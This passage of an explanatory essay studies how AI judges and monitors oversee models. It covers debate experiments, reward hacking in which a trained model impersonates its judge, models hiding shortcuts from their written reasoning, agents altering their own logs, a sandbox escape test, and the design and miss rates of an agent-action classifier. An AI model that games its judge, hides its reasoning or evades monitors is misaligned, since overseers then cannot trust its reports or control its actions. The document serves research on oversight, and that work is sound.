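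Researchers compare two set-ups. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer, and in most versions the judge can question it before ruling. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers over a few rounds, and the judge picks one. In a common variant of debate, one model proposes an answer and a second model, the critic, looks for faults in it.

### A mistake the judge missed

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics. In one question, a boss gives a secretary nine letters to type during the day, numbered 1 to 9 in order of delivery, and puts each on top of the pile. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. When leaving for lunch, the secretary says letter 8 is already typed. How many typing orders are possible after lunch?

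The model reasoned that the secretary has either typed each of letters 1 to 7 or left it in the pile, which allows $2^7 = 128$ piles. Letter 9 then arrives on top and the secretary works down, so each pile gives one order and the answer is 128. The judge, a weaker model, went through these steps and accepted them.

The mistake is the assumption about letter 9. The secretary may have typed it before lunch, or it may arrive when some of the older letters are already done. If $k$ older letters remain, letter 9 can take any of $k+1$ places in the order, or none, which makes $k+2$ orders for each pile:

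$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 448 + 256 = 704.$$

An opponent could have exposed the flaw in one sentence by pointing out that the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch. The judge could have checked that without solving the problem.

That example had no opponent, but another question from the same experiments did. The first model had to find the smallest possible value of an expression and answered with about 15.86. The critic objected that this value could never occur, because an equation that needed three positive solutions had only one real solution. The judge worked through the objection and ruled against the answer. The true minimum is about 15.97, so the size of the wrong answer would not have raised suspicion.

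### The original claim and the early tests

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models by having them debate each other, with a person as the judge. The proposal depends on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If that is true, honest debaters will win more often, and training models to win will also make them more honest.

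The early experiments gave mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judge couldn't see. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, partly because the debaters could quote the text. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues let judges see everything, and debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

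According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), consultancy did worse than debate in experiments where researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right only 50% of the time. A real model usually argues for the answer it thinks is right, so this comparison makes debate look better than it might in practice.

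### Newer models and fairer comparisons

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed that handicap. The proposer argued for its own answer, and the critic could agree or disagree. The judge saw the whole problem and decided whether the answer was correct. The table shows how much debate improved the judge's verdicts compared with consultancy, on a 100-point score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

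| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Visual logic puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual logic puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two differences could be due to chance. In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge. The judge also did much less checking once a critic joined, and tended to summarise what the critic said.

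A bigger gap in general ability doesn't explain which pairs gained. Qwen3.5-35B solved 65% of the programming problems on its own and its judge solved 52%. That pair didn't gain, though its gap was wider than that of the programming pair that did. But Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

Where debate helped, it reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. Nearly all of the reduction came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit.

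The evidence on human judges is more limited. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical development, then Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both statements (debate) or for only one (consultancy). Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

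Judging from the published percentages, the debate group had only about 90 people and the consultancy group about 80. Guessing between two options gives 50%, so the debate group started unusually low and would probably have improved a little on a second try anyway. Its final score alone could be luck, but another group also read debates before discussing them, and the two groups together were right about 61% of the time, which is clearly better than guessing. The consultancy score is close to what people would get by believing the consultant, who argued for each statement equally often.

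Recchia and colleagues set a harder test, because their model gave its own best answer. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, an early chat model. Half of them also read a one-turn argument for each option. The model alone was right 75% of the time, people who only chatted with it 69%, and people who also read the arguments 73%. The arguments may have helped a little, but people would have done at least as well by accepting the model's answers.

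Recchia's team also reanalysed a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a model outperformed both people and models working alone. On factual questions, conversations that led to right answers were shorter, averaging 4.5 turns from the person, compared with 5.6 for those that led to wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. If so, the people weren't really catching the model's mistakes, and their advantage would disappear once the model knew everything they did. Harder questions may also have taken longer, which could explain the difference in length.

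### Does a second voice cancel the first?

In the model from the opening section, $p$ is the net pressure in one side's favour. With two debaters, A and B, the overseer therefore rules for A when

$$e + k(p_A - p_B) > 0.$$

When two debaters are equally persuasive, their pressure on the judge cancels out and the judge can decide on the evidence. Otherwise, the more persuasive debater keeps an advantage unrelated to the merits of its case. Football referees always hear two sides, yet the home bias in added time is largest when a strong club hosts a weak one, though nobody has shown that the clubs' arguments cause it.

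Carro and colleagues observed the cancelling in experiments with AI judges. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 either true or false background beliefs about a topic, then measured how often it chose the correct statement before and after reading arguments.

| Background beliefs | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 91% | 93% | 92% | 75% |
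| False | 13% | 8% | 11% | 21% |

A single consultant pulled judges away from their starting beliefs, whether those were true or false, while two opposed debaters hardly moved them. Debate protected well-informed judges from being misled but did not help misinformed ones, because judges keep their starting beliefs when the pressure from each side cancels out.

Other judges responded differently to debate. When judges held planted false beliefs, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%, about what it would get by guessing.

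Some debaters can also be more persuasive than others. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion before an AI judge. In debates where both sides spoke at once, each model argued both positions, so none could benefit from having the easier side. OpenAI's o3 still won more than 70% of the time. On a factual question, the same skill could help a debater win with a wrong answer.

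Speaking order also affects the judge's decision. When the debaters took turns, the second could answer the first and had the last word. The judge favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models. Researchers can remove this advantage by having both sides write at the same time, and they can also show the judge the arguments in both orders.

The same experiments offer some support for the premise that lying is harder. The researchers asked each model for its view several times before the debates, and the models won more often when they argued for what they believed. But they may have won because the judge already agreed with them, since it chose the same side in 78% to 86% of its rulings on a given question, largely regardless of which debater argued for it. When another model compared the arguments themselves, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer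 and more relevant.

The models also tailored their positions to their audience. When the researchers described a judge whose values conflicted with a model's own view, the model often defended the judge's side. A debater can also mislead without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a judge may reach the right verdict on a claim and still come away with a slanted view of the evidence because of how a truthful debater framed it.

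Adding judges can help, provided they don't pressure each other. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate, gave their verdicts and then discussed them. Judges in the minority changed their verdicts 25% of the time and those in the majority 8%. When the panel had to agree, minority judges changed 54% of the time and majority judges 5%. Requiring agreement also lowered the panel's accuracy from 49% to 44%. A vote without discussion avoids this conformity among judges.

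### When approval is the reward

So far, the models have argued without learning from the verdict. In training, the verdict is the reward. Let $q$ be the share of a policy model's answers that are right, and let $a_r$ and $a_w$ be the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong answers. The average reward is

$$R = q\,a_r + (1-q)\,a_w.$$

The model can raise this by getting more answers right, which increases $q$, or by making wrong answers more convincing, which increases $a_w$. Turning a wrong answer into a right one gains $a_r - a_w$ on average.

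Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the answers are right, and that the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.77, and correcting a wrong answer raises its expected reward by 0.60. If the model learns to present wrong answers so well that the judge accepts 90% of them, the average reward rises to 0.94, which could look like progress although the answers are no better. Correcting a wrong answer now gains only 0.05, so training gives the model little incentive to get better at the task.

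*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) shows that training on people's ratings can reward answers that are convincing but factually wrong.

Kenton and colleagues found a similar effect with an AI judge in a 2026 experiment. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each answer, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to check progress.

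When the model trained alone, its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. It had learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary opponent. About 90% of its answers contained these comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The letters example comes from the later part of such a run. After reaching 128, the model added remarks that "Bob", the opponent, could find no flaws and that the judge thought the logic was clean. Over training, the judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

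The model applied these tricks easily to problems it had never seen. In a test with less training data, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

### An opponent that also learns to persuade

The researchers then added a critic to the training, which earned a reward of $1-r$ when the first model earned $r$. The same underlying model learned both roles, and only the first role's opening answer matters for later use. Accuracy now peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the first model no longer impersonated the judge. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

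Slower training may explain some of the difference in how long accuracy lasted. The debate runs used a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the first model to solve problems. A model that changes more slowly will take longer to learn to fool a judge. A solo run at the same pace would show how much of the improvement came from the critic. Slower training probably isn't the whole explanation, because accuracy in the debate runs levelled off after about 40% of training and did not later collapse.

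The critic also learned to persuade. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post on the experiment, that the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that an answer contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. When its critiques could be any length, it won almost every time and accuracy collapsed. Limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words prevented this but may also have stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors.

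Telling the critic to be honest didn't work. The standard instructions called it an "Honest Broker" whose duty was to confirm correct answers, but late in training it rarely conceded anything, because it was rewarded for getting answers rejected. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations. Letting the first model reply helped that judge, although the first model also resorted to writing in capitals and making accusations.

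Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues a case regardless of guilt. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the first model learns to give correct answers. This argument holds only if the judge can detect most of the lies. Kenton and colleagues mention a concurrent experiment in which the first model's accuracy rose even though the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. So verdicts can get worse and still provide a useful training signal, but a developer could not rely on them for other purposes, such as approving an agent's actions.

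The researchers also trained a critic with access to the correct answers. It learned to recognise wrong solutions, but when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from them. Access to the correct answers didn't make the critic persuasive, which counts against the hope that honest debaters have a natural advantage.

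Earlier work was more encouraging. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were more accurate after the debaters had trained to win. But those debaters argued for assigned answers to questions about a text, so the experiment did not test whether a model that writes its own answers would learn to fool its judge.

### Learning what to leave out

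A model can also gain by hiding something from its overseer. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes includes a plan to get a high score without properly doing the task. In October 2026, Google described a training run that acted directly on a model's written reasoning.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's use of words related to shortcuts fell by 61% during the run, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

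If we treat the 26% as the increase in shortcuts, we can estimate that for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth, from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. The words fell much more steeply than the mentioned shortcuts, perhaps because the model wrote less about each one or described it in more innocent terms.

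This was a small run, not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that training on the reasoning led the model to mention shortcuts less. An overseer who relied on the model's reasoning to find its shortcuts would have missed about one in nine at the start of the first run and more than one in three by the end.

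## Which separations can be built between an AI model and its judge, and what do they cost?

A developer can hide a model's words from its overseer to keep them from misleading it. Anthropic does this in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier rules on an agent's riskier actions without seeing the agent's explanations. Auto mode has been the default starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

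### How auto mode decides

Most of an agent's work never reaches the classifier. The agent may read and search files freely and edit files inside the user's project, where the user can review and undo its changes. The classifier approves or blocks the rest, such as system commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, it reads the same material again, reasoning step by step, and may let the action through. Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

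| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only blocks, so it can correct a mistaken block but not a mistaken approval. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 actions reaching the classifier are dangerous. The first stage alone would catch 93 of them and block about 8,500 harmless actions. With the second stage, the classifier would catch 83 and block about 400 harmless actions. Most blocks would still be mistakes, but the agent can usually find another way to do its task.

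With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The classifier saw none of the agent's arguments, but in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger and wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

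In the August 2026 comparison with paid testers, the classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while the testers blocked only six that it allowed. The testers worked in an environment Anthropic built for the study, and they might have taken more care with their own code. Anthropic's users don't seem very attentive to permission requests either. They approve 97% of them, though most are probably harmless. They are more critical of the agent's plans, and reject 39% of them.

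Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

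Published miss rates also depend heavily on the test cases. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them.

### Why the classifier doesn't hear the agent

Anthropic wanted to keep the classifier from reading an agent's "persuasive rationalizations", such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved an action. It also hides the results of the agent's commands, because a web page or file may contain planted instructions that could mislead the classifier as well as the agent.

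Adding the hidden material made the classifier worse at catching overreach. The company also tried showing it only the agent's actions. The classifier then missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for because it couldn't see their requests.

These tests support the design, but they are weaker evidence that agents had been persuading the classifier. Anthropic published no error rates for the alternatives, and the first alternative added two kinds of material at once. The company suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and also gives the agent's framing less chance to influence the decision. A test that added the same amount of neutral text would show how much of the harm came from length alone.

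The actions-only version would have had another drawback. Users can switch off a check that annoys them, so the monitor that misses the least in a test may protect them less in practice. According to Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed. OpenAI faced the same problem with an AI model that reviews code. It accepted that the model would find somewhat fewer faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a slow or noisy check.

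Hiding the agent's words is also harder when agents delegate. When one agent hands part of a task to another, its instruction appears where the user's message normally would, so the classifier watching the second agent would treat that instruction as the user's. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the instruction when the first agent issues it, while it can still be identified as the agent's own choice. The classifier also reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back to the first.

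### What the hidden words could have shown

A classifier that ignores the agent's account loses some true information, such as the log in the earlier old-branches example. Anthropic has since recovered some of this information without relying on that account. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved changes, the classifier now receives the current state of the repository, the folder that holds the project's code. Before the agent sends code elsewhere, the classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. In the model from the opening section, such facts improve the estimate of $e$ without adding to $p$.

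Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier before and after changes that mainly gave it more of this context. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version caught.

Such records don't show why the agent acted, but its written reasoning, called the chain of thought, sometimes does. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that overseers could read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that the method was imperfect and might not last.

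METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how much seeing an agent's reasoning helps a monitor. It gave agents a software task plus a second task to complete without alerting the monitor, which knew only about the first. METR set each monitor to flag 5% of innocent runs. When GPT-5 completed the second task, monitors caught it 52% of the time on average without seeing its reasoning and 80% of the time with it.

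The benefit was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of its reasoning, or because monitors already caught it very often. The test used just six main tasks and nine side tasks. As in auto mode, noticing something was often easier than judging it. Monitors commonly spotted the unrelated activity but didn't consider it suspicious enough to flag.

Reading a model's final answer is no substitute for reading its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested models with misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a model's reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence, the answer didn't. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it.

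Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has an Auto-review feature that uses a separate agent to rule on risky actions. OpenAI shows this reviewer the main agent's updates to the user and the results of relevant commands, so it has more evidence than Anthropic's classifier but is also more exposed to persuasion.

An outside test from July 2026 can't show which design is better, because the two reviewers were protecting different agents. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack the agents with planted instructions, making 720 attempts on each model. Anthropic, which commissioned the test, reports that no attempts worked against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% worked against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% worked against Claude models with no permission checks, so the agents account for nearly all of the difference. Auto-review did reduce successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about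 70%, from 19.03%. To compare the designs fairly, researchers would have to test both reviewers on the same agent.

### Both kinds of evidence are getting weaker

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. It also found that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and predicted that more intelligent models would be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

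The UK institute reported similar trends in December from its pre-release model tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the earlier models had managed only six-minute problems.

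Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they still struggled to do so consistently over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

Monitors that read only actions also did worse against newer models. The institute asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can reach. In the least protected version of the sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly every case that required the most complicated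 actions. These results don't apply directly to auto mode, which uses a different monitor, but they show that a developer can't rely on monitoring actions alone to make up for unreliable reasoning.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning also reads its excuses, and may accept them even when the model isn't trying to persuade anyone. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside a cybersecurity test that the institute was running. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder.

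Since each kind of monitor has different weaknesses, a developer can use both. Let $m_A$ be the share of dangerous actions that a monitor of actions misses and $m_R$ the share that a monitor of reasoning misses. If either can block an action and their errors are independent, the share that gets through is

$$m = m_A m_R.$$

If two monitors each miss 20% of harmful actions, only 4% get through when their misses are independent, but 20% still do when they miss exactly the same ones. Using both also blocks more harmless actions. Their false alarm rates nearly add up, because each monitor will block some harmless actions that the other would have allowed.

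Anthropic describes the two methods as complementary. The reasoning monitor could be allowed to block an action but not to clear one that the other monitor has blocked. An agent would then gain nothing by writing a good excuse, though it could still gain by writing less. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" mostly taught it to hide its intent, and Google's later training run had a similar result. Developers who want the reasoning to stay informative therefore have to give up using it as a training signal, even when it reveals bad behaviour they would like to correct.

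A monitor can also alert people after the event instead of blocking anything. OpenAI ran one on its internal coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of sessions. It raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, according to IT Brief Australia. People can read that many alerts, but only after the agent has acted. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported, but this doesn't show how many incidents both missed.

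### Six separations from sport

The table compares the separations tried in sport with their closest counterparts for AI models.

| In sport | For AI models | Why it might help | Evidence with AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral umpires | A judge model from another developer, or outside investigators | The overseer has no tie to the judged party | Indirect and mixed |
| A running track around the pitch | Showing the judge an argument as part of the case, not as an objection to its verdict | The judge feels less need to agree | One experiment, with a modest benefit |
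| Letting only the captain speak | Hiding the agent's explanations | The agent can't persuade the monitor | One internal company test |
| Two challenges per team | A cap on blocked attempts | The agent can't keep trying | In use, but no published test of its effect |
| Pitch tracking | Running the code, or reading system records | Argument can't change a measurement | Good, where something can be measured |
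| A panel of judges | Several models that vote separately | They may have different weaknesses | Little on resistance to persuasion |

Auto mode has no equivalent of a neutral umpire. When Anthropic described the system, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and judged other Claude models. OpenAI's reviewer also belongs to the same model family as the agent it judges. Vaughan (2026), who blogs about OpenAI's coding tools, cites data from the code-sharing site GitHub in which AI reviewers made fewer comments on code from their own product than on code from others. The reviewers may have been lenient, or the tools may have fixed the faults they could recognise before submitting the code. In *Jagged Judges*, one model gave way more often to itself than to other companies' models, and another gave way to itself less often.

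Giving the reviewer a different goal from the agent it judges may matter as much as having a different developer build it. Claw Times quotes OpenAI's explanation that the main agent is "optimized to complete the user's task" and may therefore treat an approval step as an obstacle. A reviewer with the narrower job of ruling on the action doesn't have that incentive. Separating the goals in this way is the closest AI counterpart to paying referees a salary that doesn't depend on who wins.

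Developers can also appoint outsiders to investigate their models. After security incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides must consent to an extension. METR's access depends on an agreement with the company whose models it is investigating, unlike in cricket, where the governing body could impose neutral umpires on a home team.

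One way to separate an AI judge from the party it judges is to change how arguments reach it. The models Kim and Khashabi tested switched answers less often when they compared two arguments side by side than when one came as a user's objection. This has little downside, because the judge still reads the whole argument. Another separation keeps the agent away from the records that a monitor uses. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI found agents trying to alter the logs of their own runs. Auto mode's default rules block actions that disable logging or change the agent's own permissions.

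Anthropic limits blocked attempts much as baseball limits failed challenges. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode hands control back to the user, or ends the session if no user is present. *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a similar "circuit breaker" in Codex, which ends the agent's turn after repeated denials. If the classifier mistakenly blocks 0.4% of actions, a well-behaved agent would reach twenty blocks after about 5,000 classified actions, on average. In practice it might reach the limit sooner, because the classifier may repeat the same mistake on similar actions.

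Baseball's limit filters out weak cases because a catcher saves his challenges in case he needs one later. The cap doesn't have this effect, because an agent has no reason to hold back unless its training gives it one. The agent also doesn't appeal in the ordinary sense, since Anthropic tells it to look for a safer approach instead. The classifier then judges the new action without receiving any objection to the old verdict.

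Measurement works best for code. OpenAI found that its code reviewer caught more real faults and raised fewer false alarms when it could inspect the whole project and run the code. A programmer's confident comment doesn't change whether the program works. Running code takes time and computing power, though, and it only checks what someone has written a test for.

A fixed rule can also replace judgement. In auto mode, the classifier is meant never to approve sending private code or secrets to outsiders, whatever the user has said. No argument should change the verdict, but a user with a good reason to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

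Auto mode has several checks but no panel of judges. One check scans incoming material for planted instructions, the classifier rules on actions, and further checks cover delegation. Each looks at different material, so they are less likely to fail together than several judges reading the same transcript. Split votes on a panel can help identify verdicts that are likely to flip, but they don't establish that the panel would resist an agent that tried to persuade all its members. A panel also multiplies the cost of every verdict, and its members may share blind spots if their training was similar.

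### Where the comparison fails

An AI judge has no crowd to face and no career to protect, so separations that work by removing those fears won't help. *Jagged Judges* suggests that training on human preferences may instead have made the judge agreeable, although nobody seems to have traced a judge's flips to that training. If this explanation is right, developers could reduce the sensitivity $k$ by training the judge differently, whereas sport has mostly had to change the referee's surroundings. In baseball, an earlier argument may also affect a later call, but developers can prevent this by starting each case with a fresh copy of the judge.

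Repetition is a greater problem for AI than for sport, because a club meets the same referee a few times a season, while a policy model in training can submit millions of answers to one judge. To check whether the model is exploiting that judge, developers can also score its answers with a second judge that isn't used in training, as Liu and colleagues did. Anthropic applied the same principle when it let Apollo retest the classifier on attacks Anthropic hadn't seen.

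Hiding the judged party's words also works much less well in training. Auto mode can hide what the agent says about a command because the command has the same effect regardless. But a judge scoring an essay, a medical answer or a mathematical proof is scoring the words themselves. Kenton and colleagues' model put its flattering remarks about the judge in its answers, and a developer can't remove everything persuasive from an answer without also removing the reasoning the judge has to check.

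When the judge and the judged party are copies of the same model, they may also share mistakes. A biased umpire usually knows the rule he is misapplying, but a judge model may approve a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. Using a model from another developer may help, but only if the two developers' training has produced different errors.

Many AI verdicts also can't be checked the way umpires' calls can be checked with pitch tracking. A test can show whether a program runs, but not whether a user who asked for a tidy-up would have agreed to the model deleting a colleague's branch. The user could answer that question, but asking every time would bring back the interruptions that Anthropic built auto mode to avoid.
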